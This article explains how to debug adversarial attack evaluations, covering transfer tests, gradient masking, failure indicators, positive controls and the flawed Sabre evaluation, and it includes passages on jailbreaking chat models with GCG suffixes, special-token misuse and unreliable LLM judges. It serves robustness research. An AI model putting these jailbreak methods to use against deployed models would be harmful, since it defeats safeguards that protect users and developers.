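# Sanity checks for adversarial attack implementations: is a zero transfer rate a bug or a finding?

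## Why a transfer rate of zero has two explanations

An adversarial attack tries to find an input that makes a machine-learning model misbehave, such as a photograph with faintly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels, or a prompt that gets a chat model to write what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers build such inputs to learn how badly a model can fail, and they often test whether inputs built against one model also work on another. A transfer rate of zero, meaning that none of them do, may reflect the models themselves or a mistake in the attack code, and the reported number is the same either way.

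### How the search works

Most of these attacks are optimisation-based: a program searches for an input that makes a loss small, where the loss measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write the problem for images as

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y_t;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

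Here $x$ is the original image, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the change to it. The goal class $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to output, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is often the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the goal class, so the loss is 2.30 at a probability of 10% and 0.11 at 90%. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In the example below, it caps the change to each pixel.

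The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update,

$$x^{\text{new}} = \Pi\big(x^{\text{old}} - \alpha \,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. Take an image of two pixels, 0.50 and 0.20, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. Partway through the search the change is (+0.02, −0.01), so the pixels stand at 0.52 and 0.19. The program computes the gradient there and gets (−1.5, +0.4), which means that raising the first pixel lowers the loss, and so does lowering the second. PGD keeps only the signs and moves both pixels by a full step, to 0.54 and 0.17. The first pixel is now 0.04 from its original value, more than the budget allows, and the projection puts it at 0.53. The other is exactly 0.03 away and stays. To a first approximation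 the loss has changed by −1.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × (−0.02) = −0.023. If the model gave the goal class a probability of 10% before the step, it now gives it about 10.2%, and the program repeats the update, often hundreds of times. (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update with a plus sign, because their attack climbs the loss on the correct label instead of descending the loss on a wrong one.)

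Text can't be nudged this way, because a prompt consists of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, and no token lies a hundredth of the way towards another. A text attack such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient; Zou et al., 2023) therefore swaps whole tokens, usually in a suffix added to the prompt, and uses gradients only to help choose which swaps to try.

### Source, target and transfer

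The search runs on the source model. A transfer test then tries the finished input, without further optimisation, on a different model, the target model. Transfer matters to attackers because they can often optimise on a model whose parameters are public and then attack one whose parameters are secret. Adversarial images often transfer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, notes that this happens even between models with different architectures and training data. A transfer rate of zero between two image classifiers is therefore a little surprising.

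Source success is the share of attempts that work on the source model, and the transfer rate is the share that work on the target. The transfer rate depends on which attempts are in the denominator. Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts, 40 of them work on the source, and 10 of those 40 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 10% if the denominator is all attempts, or 25% if it is only the attempts that worked on the source. Now suppose a bug makes every attempt fail on the source, and none works on the target either. The transfer rate over all attempts is 0%, which looks like a valid result. Over the attempts that worked on the source, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined because the experiment produced no working attacks whose transfer it could measure.

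### Six conditions behind the number

A transfer rate measures something about the two models only if all of these hold:

1. The source model's gradient leads towards inputs that work.
2. The search converges.
3. The finished input obeys the rules of the evaluation.
4. It works on the source model.
5. It reaches the target model unaltered.
6. The judge (the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an output counts as a success) recognises success.

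A break at any point in this chain can produce a zero, whether or not the models share the weakness.

The gradient can fail because of how the source model computes its answer. Under gradient masking, adversarial inputs exist within the budget, but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. A search on such a model tends to end with an input that neither fools the source model nor transfers to others. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, write that evaluators in classical image work only had to ensure a smooth gradient that leads to adversarial examples, but a transfer test needs more checks than that.

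Even with an informative gradient, an attack can fail because the search stops too early. On small image datasets, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image, and each time the loss levelled off at a similar value after a few iterations. Other models need far more iterations. The 2019 guidelines mention cases that took a million, and recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. A search can also run to completion and fail because its target is slightly wrong. Language models assign high probability to whitespace tokens at certain positions in a chat, and if the target output in the loss omits them, much of the search goes into making the model less likely to produce whitespace. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that this mistake can cut GCG's success against Meta's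 Llama-2-7B-chat by 28%. The mistake doesn't crash the code, and the missing characters are mostly invisible in the printed text.

An attack search that breaks the rules usually succeeds too often, because it has too much freedom. GCG implementations should exclude special tokens, the control markers that separate the speakers in a chat and that ordinary users cannot type. Beyer and colleagues found that even widely used implementations often let some through. This inflates the success rate on the source model, but it can also produce a transfer rate of zero. If the target's interface strips out tokens that users may not send, the attack arrives damaged and may fail every time.

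Routine processing can do similar damage. Saving an image rounds its pixel values, and converting tokens to text and back may give different tokens. The setup around the input matters too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations, varying the chat template, the token filter, the numerical precision and the presence of a system message, and success ranged from 47% to 85%. These attacks all targeted a single model, so they don't measure transfer directly. But they suggest that if a researcher formats prompts differently for the source and the target, a difference in success may not be due to the model alone.

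The next step is to judge the output, which is trivial for image classifiers because the label either matches the goal class or doesn't. For chat models, the judge is often another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on attacked outputs, from a collection of 6,642, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a target look robust. However, the study is stronger evidence of the reverse error, marking harmless answers as harmful, because its annotators labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful.

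### Why success proves itself and failure does not

Anyone who claims a successful attack can share the input for others to run. The claim holds if the input obeys the rules and a person has read the output and agrees that it is what the attacker wanted and that the target does not produce it without the attack. This is true even if the gradient was poor or the search stopped at a tenth of its proper length. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, provided this kind of evidence against recent defences for language models. They tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They also verified the attacks by hand to make sure that they were not exploiting the scoring.

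A failed attack produces no example that proves the result. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical theorem and the evaluation to its proof, because the claim covers every possible attack. A flaw in a proof removes the reason to believe the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem is false. Likewise, if a researcher finds a bug behind a transfer rate of zero, it is still an open question whether the attack transfers.

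Claims about transfer are often narrower than that, for example that GCG suffixes optimised on model A do not work on model B. Such a claim does not have to cover every attack, but it still requires the named attack to have run properly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions holds with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. All six then hold with a probability of $0.95^6$, or about 74%. Suppose also that the models had a 50% chance of sharing the weakness before the test, that a sound test would always detect a shared weakness, and that a broken test always gives zero. After a zero, the probability that the models do not share the weakness is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.26), or about 79%. If further checks reduce the chance that any condition is broken to 2%, the same zero gives a probability of about 98%.

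### Positive controls

The most direct check is a positive control, a test in which a working attack should succeed. If the attack fails there too, we can learn little from its failure elsewhere.

Zimmermann and colleagues modify the defended model so that it is known to have adversarial examples. For a given image, they sample some altered versions well inside the perturbation budget and others at its edge, then replace only the model's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups without error. The clean image belongs to the inner group, so every edge sample is a valid adversarial example, and a working attack should find one. They then run the defence's original evaluation on this modified model, alongside a random search that shows how hard the test is. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team later broke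 the other two.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check for text attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Two attacks that predate GCG, ARCA and GBDA, had made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic words at most 8% of the time, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the team used brute force on GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack, to collect cases in which some short input makes the model produce a very unlikely next token. Every case therefore had a solution, but ARCA found one in only 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still reached only 30.6% and 9.5%, so the low success rates on Vicuna could not show that it was robust. The team conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against aligned models, and GCG appears to be that attack,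 given the success rates that Beyer and colleagues report.

Both controls test the search on a single model. A transfer test also has to deliver the input to a target model and judge its output, so it needs its own control, which is a target on which the attack should work. The easiest to set up is the source model itself, loaded through the code that normally runs the target. A stricter control is a close relative of the source, such as another model from the same family.

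Running every possible control takes a lot of time and compute, so in practice researchers rely on three checks. The first is a loss curve, which plots the attack's loss against the number of optimisation steps and shows whether the gradient is informative and whether the search has converged. Pintor and colleagues turn this kind of reading into six automatic indicators of failure, but warn that a model can pass all six and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. The second check is to reproduce a baseline. Researchers rerun a published attack on the model where it first worked and compare the success rates, which tests whether the attack works on its source model. The third is to inspect the finished inputs and the resulting outputs, to check whether the input is within the rules, whether it reaches the model intact and whether the judge has scored the output correctly.

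## Seven image defences re-tested by reading the attack's loss curve

In experiments by Pintor and colleagues, two image classifiers each labelled 48% of test images correctly under attack, a measure called robust accuracy. One had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and its 48% held up. The other was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. Its developers had attacked it with only 10 steps of PGD, and with 100 steps its robust accuracy fell to 0%. The 48% figure alone could not distinguish the two classifiers, but the records of the attack runs showed a difference.

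The team repeated the original evaluations of seven published defences, including the ensemble, on 100 images each. Other researchers had already broken six of them, so the team could test whether automatic checks would catch faults that experts had found by hand. Nobody had yet broken the seventh, deep neural rejection, which four members of the team had helped to build. The controls were the adversarially trained model and an undefended network, which the attack fooled every time, as expected.

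The checks look for six failures, and the team call each check an indicator:

| Indicator | Fires when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| I1, unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or the code cannot compute it | replace the faulty component with a smooth stand-in |
| I2, unstable predictions | the loss jumps between almost identical inputs | average the gradient over many nearby inputs |
| I3, silent success | the search found a working input but returned one that fails | return the best input found |
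| I4, incomplete optimisation | the loss is still falling at the end | take more steps, or larger ones |
| I5, transfer failure | the finished input works on the source model but not on the target | include every part of the target in the attack |
| I6, unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a perturbation budget | change the loss |

The researcher checks I1 and I2 before running the attack, because an attack that follows a useless gradient wastes compute. These two checks need only ten images. The researcher then runs the attack, checks I3, I4 and I5 on the result, makes the repairs and runs the attack again. If it still fails and none of the five indicators has fired, the researcher checks I6 with one more run on ten images.

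### Zero gradients

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, shows how a model can look almost perfectly robust because of a rounding error. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Distillation pushes the correct logit far above the others. If it leads by 110, every other class has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or roughly $10^{-48}$. The smallest positive 32-bit float is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores 0 for those classes and exactly 1 for the correct one. An attack that tries to raise the loss on the correct label needs the gradient of that loss, which is $p_i - 1$ for the correct logit and $p_i$ for each of the others. These values are all zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

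I1 flagged this model, which had 95% robust accuracy under the original attack. The team then ran the attack on the logits instead of the softmax output, and robust accuracy fell to 1%.

The same fault occurs in undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and found that many of the images on which an attack failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$. They fixed this by targeting the second most likely class, because the loss on a class to which the model assigns a low probability is large enough to give a usable gradient. On a version of the network with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations), this cut accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for voting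 ballots. Two of its networks produced zero gradients after training, again because of extreme confidence and limited numerical precision, and a modified loss overcame the problem.

### Gradients that point in random directions

A gradient can also exist but be useless. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Another of the seven defences applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it, which makes the loss vary from one call to the next.

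I2 measures this variability. It compares the loss $L_0$ at the image with the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s$ slightly altered copies:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The team used 100 copies within a distance of 0.001 and set the alarm at 10%. Suppose there were only four copies, and the loss was 2.00 at the image and 2.02, 1.97, 2.01 and 2.04 nearby. The relative differences are 1%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 2%, so $V$ is 1.25% and the alarm stays off. If the nearby losses are 2.90, 1.20, 2.60 and 1.10, $V$ is 40%, close to the 41% average the team measured for k-WTA. The random transformations reached the cap of 100%, while the undefended network averaged 2% and the adversarially trained one less than 0.1%.

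The repair is expectation over transformation (EoT), which replaces the single gradient with an average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x + \eta_i),$$

where each $\eta_i$ is a small random change to the image. The jumps mostly cancel and the overall slope remains. (If the defence itself is random, the attacker can average over its own random transformations instead.) The price is $m$ gradients per step where ordinary PGD needs one.

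On k-WTA, the team averaged across 2,000 random changes and fixed two further faults described below, which reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. I4 still fired on 6% of the images and I6 on two of ten, so the repaired attack could still have been stronger. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already used 20,000 random changes per step against a k-WTA model and reduced its accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The two teams may not have tested identical models, but the remaining 9% is probably due more to weakness in the attack than to strength in the defence.

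### The last point and the best point

One fault in the k-WTA evaluation was that the attack library returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier image had fooled the model. Many programs do this, and people usually define PGD this way. Tramèr and colleagues themselves describe it as taking the point after the final step. Suppose the loss over five steps runs 2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, and the model mislabels the image only when the loss is 0.4. The attack succeeds at the third step but returns the fifth image, which the model labels correctly. This matters a lot when the loss is jumpy but rarely when it is smooth, because the last point on a smooth loss is close to the best one.

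I3 detects the error by checking every point along the path. It fired on 23% of the images in the original k-WTA evaluation. The evaluation had counted each of those images as robust even though the search had found an adversarial version of it. Because the model is deterministic, returning the best point should have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% without any improvement to the search.

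Pintor and colleagues found the error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. They fixed it with a wrapper that records the best input found during the search and returns it. Three years later, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still described keeping the best input as an improvement over many existing libraries.

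In a transfer test the consequences are worse, because the researcher may never look at the image before sending it to the target model. AutoAttack, a package that runs several attacks automatically, can cause a related problem because it returns the original image if its search fails. The target then labels the unaltered image correctly, and the researcher records a failed transfer even though there was no attack to transfer. Checking every finished image on the source model first would expose both errors.

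### Has the loss stopped falling?

I4 checks convergence. A raw loss curve can go up as well as down, so the team first replace it with the best loss so far, which can only fall or stay level. Write $b_i$ for the best loss after $i$ steps, with $b_0$ as the loss at the start. They then ask how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{b_{n-k} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n} .$$

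With $k = 10$, the alarm goes off at 1%. Take an attack whose best loss falls from 2.00 to 0.50 and then, over the last ten steps, to 0.44. The late improvement is 0.06 and the total improvement is 1.56, so

$$D = \frac{0.50 - 0.44}{2.00 - 0.44} = \frac{0.06}{1.56} \approx 3.8\% .$$

The attack has not converged. It would have passed only if it had improved by less than about 0.015 over those ten steps. A fall of 0.06 at the end could easily look flat on a plot of the whole curve.

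In the evaluation of the ensemble, I4 fired on all 100 images. (The paper's text has I5 here, but its results table has I4, which also matches the definition.) The alarm is less informative than it sounds because the attack had only ten steps and $k$ is also ten, so the "last ten steps" are the entire search and $D$ equals 1 whenever the loss falls at all. The step size shows the problem more directly. Each step could move a pixel by 0.003, so ten steps could move it by at most 0.030, while the budget was 0.031. Starting from the original image, the attack could not reach the edge of the permitted region. A hundred steps let it move farther and change direction, and robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

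Short searches can also distort comparisons between models. Lee and Chandrakasan compared a network trained with unusually strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) with one trained without it. Weight decay could seem protective after five PGD steps, when accuracy was 7.11% with it and 0.12% without it, but after 100 steps accuracy with it was also below 0.1%.

An attack's steps can be too small as well as too few. The original tests of two of the seven defences used PGD without its sign operation, so a pixel with a small gradient hardly moved. With a gradient of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel moves by one millionth per step, so 50 steps barely change it. One of these defences, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, tries to detect adversarial inputs by measuring how the model's decision changes around an image. I4 fired on 74% of its images. Restoring the sign and doubling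 the number of steps to 100 cut robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. The other defence, deep neural rejection, adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. I4 fired on all its images, and the attack sometimes also got stuck inside the reject class. More steps and a loss that steers away from that class cut robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

A flat loss curve can mean that the search has converged or that it never moved. The average $D$ was 0.00000 for both the adversarially trained control and defensive distillation, but the search had converged on the control, while on defensive distillation it never moved because the gradient was zero. These cases can't be distinguished using I4 alone, which is one reason to check I1 first.

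An attack can also minimise its loss successfully and still fail because the loss is the wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in many of the 13 defence evaluations they examined, where even an optimiser guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss might not have produced a misclassified image. More computation can't fix such an attack, and its loss curve can look normal throughout.

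### Transfer failure in a defence based on JPEG compression

One of the seven defences compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative, and an attack that tries to compute gradients through it stops with an error. Das and colleagues, who proposed the defence, therefore attacked the network without the compression step and then tested the resulting images on the full system. Of the seven evaluations, this was the closest to an ordinary transfer test, with the undefended network as the source model and the defended system as the target.

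They used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Its images end up just past the decision boundary, so a little compression may push them back. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the attack, I5 fired on 78% of the images and robust accuracy was 74%.

To repair the attack, they ran it on the complete system using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program compresses the image in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats compression as if it changed nothing, which is roughly true for a mildly compressed photograph, and passes the gradient through unchanged. They also applied BPDA to a second troublesome layer and replaced DeepFool with a PGD attack that makes the misclassification as confident as possible. These changes reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

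The target was therefore vulnerable, and the low transfer rate was poor evidence of robustness. But the repaired attack uses the target's own computation, so it is no longer a transfer test and doesn't show that the images made on the bare network should have transferred.

The main difficulty with I5 is that it fires whenever an attack works on the source and fails on the target, which is all a failed transfer is. I5 was useful in the JPEG case because the source was the target with one component removed, so a large gap pointed to that component. Between two models trained separately, the same gap could come from a damaged input, a weak attack or a real difference between the models. I5 also doesn't fire for a transfer rate of zero if the attack fails on the source too.

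I1 to I4, run on the source model alone, are more useful in that situation. They test whether the search worked, but not whether the input reached the target intact. They also don't show how far the search should continue after its first success, which matters in a later case on targeted attacks.

### Would a stronger off-the-shelf attack have been enough?

Reading loss curves takes effort, and a researcher might prefer to run the strongest available attack package and rely on the result. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* calls testing on AutoAttack an unwritten rule for defences. Pintor and colleagues tried two of AutoAttack's components, both versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which avoids the softmax. The table gives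 robust accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Defence | Main alarms on the original attack | Original | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I1, I6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | I2, I3, I4, I6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | I2, I3, I4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
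| Ensemble diversity | I4, I6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weakness into a strength | I4, I6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (transfer) | I5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | I4, I6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

In four of the seven rows, the better of the two automatic attacks comes within two percentage points of the hand-repaired one. In these rows, the original attack was too short, took bad steps or used a saturated loss. In the other three, the model's loss is jumpy, random or impossible to differentiate, and the best automatic result overestimates robustness by 12 to 50 points. Running only one of the automatic attacks would have been risky, because the cross-entropy version left distillation at 99%, higher than in the original evaluation.

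### How far to trust the alarms

I6 rests on a simple argument. Without a budget, the attack may change an image into anything, including a photograph of a different class. An adversarial input therefore certainly exists, and if the search cannot find one, the search is at fault. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a similar test on defences that compress images to remove an attack. With 400 steps of PGD and a large budget, every model failed except one called Hyperprior, and the study attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. (The next section covers tests that vary the budget.)

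But I6 triggers very readily. Pintor and colleagues ran the two AutoPGD attacks on six further models, all published as robust, and it triggered on every one. The unlimited attack failed on between two and five images out of ten for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This is a fair judgement of the evidence, since one failed image in ten is enough to trigger I6. It doesn't show that the models are much weaker than published, because the team did not repair these attacks and measure the drop in robustness. An indicator that triggers on every model in a group also can't help anyone choose between them. I6 did not trigger on the adversarially trained control, but that model was tested with ordinary PGD, so the difference might be due to the attack rather than the models.

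The team chose the thresholds for I2 and I4 using the same nine models on which they report the results, with ten images per model, so the paper gives little evidence of how often the alarms would be wrong elsewhere. This is a minor concern for I2, because any threshold between 10% and 30% would have given the same verdicts. The team deliberately made both thresholds strict because they considered missing a flawed evaluation worse than questioning a sound one.

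A stronger attack may still exist when none of the six indicators fires, but one of the team's examples comes close to an exception. They repeated an attack on a malware detector for Android apps, where the attacker may only add objects to an app. Robust accuracy was 58% with up to 5 additions and 0% with 25, and no indicator fired at either budget. The detector is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and can't send the search in the wrong direction. The 58% therefore looks like a real property of the detector at that budget, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to deep networks.

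### Tools that automate the checking

More recent work has tried to automate parts of this debugging. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks against nine image classifiers. Its program wraps the model, counts every forward and backward pass, stops the attack after 2,000 passes and keeps the best input found. It then scores the attack by how closely its results across all perturbation budgets match the best that any implementation achieved, with 100% as a perfect match.

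The score depended heavily on who had written the code. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, AutoPGD scored 90.9% in the library AdvLib and 26% in ART. Part of that gap comes from the limit on computation. ART's version restarted the search from five random points by default, while AdvLib's used one, so ART's ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the original code from AutoPGD's developers scored 36.2% in one setting, against 95.9% for AdvLib, apparently because the two used different default losses. Reproducing a result with the official code therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

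Cinà and colleagues also record each attack's success rate with no limit on perturbation size, where a working attack should reach 100%. The BB attack in the Foolbox library reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark covers untargeted attacks on image classifiers and does not test whether adversarial inputs transfer to a second model.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes a screen for gradient masking that runs before any attack, and claims that it detects 92% of 12 known cases. That figure is doubtful because Talluri chose the main threshold to reach 92% on those same 12 cases. The main signal also fires when the average size of the gradient is *large*, so defensive distillation, with gradients of zero, would pass that part of the screen, though two other signals supplement it. On ten public models, the main signal flagged the two with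 the lowest robust accuracy, but low accuracy under a strong attack is not evidence of masking.

A more ambitious approach is to have a language model do the whole job. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the paper and code of a defence and asked them to produce adversarial images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that teachers rewrote as exercises. In the later conference version, the best group of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Much of the difficulty lies in the code itself. The researchers started with 211 papers that had public code, and after a few hours of manual work on each they could get only 46 to run.

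## Sabre and DeepSec: results that no working attack should produce

The indicators in the previous section need working attack code. A reader with only a paper's tables can still look for combinations of results that a sound evaluation can't produce. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues list the main comparisons to make. In 2024, these comparisons showed from the published numbers alone that the attacks on a defence called Sabre had not worked.

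### Why extra options can't hurt an attacker

Most of these comparisons follow from one fact: an attacker who gains an option can still use the old ones. Let $S$ be the set of inputs an attacker may submit, and $A(S)$ the robust accuracy under the best possible attack from that set. If a larger set $T$ contains everything in $S$, then $A(T) \le A(S)$. A real attack may miss some working inputs, so the measured accuracy $M$ is never lower than $A$. Now suppose that the measured accuracy is higher with the larger set. Then

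$$M(T) > M(S) \ge A(S) \ge A(T),$$

and the attack on $T$ has missed adversarial inputs for at least $M(T) - M(S)$ of the images. If accuracy is 40% with a budget of 0.1 and 55% with a budget of 0.2, the second attack missed at least 15 images in every 100. It may have missed all 55.

A larger budget should never lower an attack's success, because an image within 0.1 of the original is also within 0.2. The guidelines recommend a budget sweep, which plots accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches 0%. Attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model need only one run, since the researcher can sort the resulting images by their distance from the originals. But accuracy on a curve made this way can never rise with the budget, so the curve can't reveal an attack that does worse with a larger budget. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, so its measured accuracy can rise.

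An attack with no limit on its perturbation should succeed on every image (the argument behind I6 in the previous section). A per-pixel budget of 0.5 is already enough to limit how accurate a classifier can be. No pixel between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The classifier must give all of them the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

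The other relations compare attacks at the same budget. A search with many steps should do at least as well as one step, because it could take that step and stop. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one who transfers images from another model, because they could submit the same images. A gradient attack should beat random noise, and the guidelines suggest trying at least 10,000 random samples per image.

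Average success rates can hide a violation. Suppose a direct attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and a transfer attack fools it on 30. The direct attack has the higher total, as expected, but if it failed on 10 of the 30 images where the transfer attack succeeded, it missed at least 10 adversarial inputs that exist. The guidelines recommend comparing attacks image by image, then looking for what the missed images have in common.

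### Exceptions

The relations hold exactly for the best possible attack, but a weak attack can violate them even if it is coded correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and moves every pixel by the whole budget. With a large budget, it can step over the region where the model is wrong and land where the model is right again.

PGD can fail in a similar way if its step size suits only one budget. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.10, more than enough to cross the range of 0.06 that a budget of 0.03 allows. A budget of 0.3 allows a range of 0.60, and a search from a random starting point can cross only a sixth of it with the same steps. Success may then fall as the budget rises, unless the step size rises too. Taking many steps can also do worse than taking one if the program returns the last image instead of the best. A very long random search may also beat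 a short gradient search.

Transfer tests are a bigger exception. The search minimises the loss on the source model, so a larger budget or a longer search doesn't have to produce images that work better on the target. A transfer rate that falls as the budget grows therefore doesn't prove there is a bug. Attacks with full access to the target should still succeed at least as often as transfer attacks, and the later case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere centres on results that break this rule. An unlimited budget would let an attacker replace an image with a genuine photograph of the goal class, so a researcher can also send such photographs through the code that delivers the attacks. If the target labels them correctly outside that code but the success count stays at zero, the fault is in delivery or scoring.

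### Sabre's published results

Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre filters an input and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) identifies several contradictions in Sabre's published results. On a dataset of spoken commands, the defended model had an accuracy of 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Elsewhere in the Sabre paper, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a plot showed high accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where a sound evaluation can give at most 10%. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P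 2024* (Carlini, 2024) puts this accuracy at over 60%. GPT-4, which Carlini prompted with the guidelines and images of the paper, read it off the plot as 92.66%. Even the lower reading means the attack missed adversarial inputs for at least half of the images.

Diallo and Patras replied to an advance copy of the critique. They wrote that Sabre removes noise and filters more strongly when there is more of it, so accuracy can rise under attack. This could be true, but it doesn't make the evaluation sound. Carlini points out that an "attack" that returns the input unchanged would have left the speech model at 83.57% accuracy, so accuracy was about 12 points higher under 20 steps of PGD than with no attack.

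Their explanation of why many-step attacks did worse than one-step attacks is more substantial. They wrote that the usual attack code keeps changing an input after the model has already misclassified it. PGD can therefore lose an adversarial example it has already found, as in the k-winners-take-all case. But this attributes the numbers to a weakness in the attack, so it is no evidence that the defence is strong. They accepted that the 10% limit at a budget of 0.5 is theoretically sound, but replied that an attack might not find the necessary changes. This comes close to conceding the point, since their figure then measures the attack rather than the defence.

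One of the paper's baselines was also too low. Adversarial training on MNIST is known to keep accuracy at around 90% with a budget of 0.3, but Diallo and Patras reported 30%. They attributed the difference to training against a 7-step attack instead of the 40-step attack used for the published baseline. The weak baseline made Sabre's improvement look much larger.

### One line of evaluation code

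The original evaluation applied BPDA, the method that had fixed the attack on JPEG compression, to Sabre's filter. Unlike JPEG compression, Sabre's filter already had a usable derivative, which BPDA discarded.

Write $p$ for the filter, $z = p(x)$ for the filtered image and $J_p$ for the matrix of the filter's derivatives. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_p(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L ,$$

and the wrapper replaces $J_p$ with the identity matrix, as if the filter changed nothing. To see how this can ruin an attack, imagine a much simpler filter that replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. Suppose the gradient at the classifier's input is (−3, +1). Both original pixels contribute equally to the average, so the correct gradient for each is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, and PGD lowers the loss by raising both. With the wrapper, PGD follows (−3, +1) instead. It raises one pixel and lowers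 the other by the same amount, the average stays the same, and the filter erases the whole attack.

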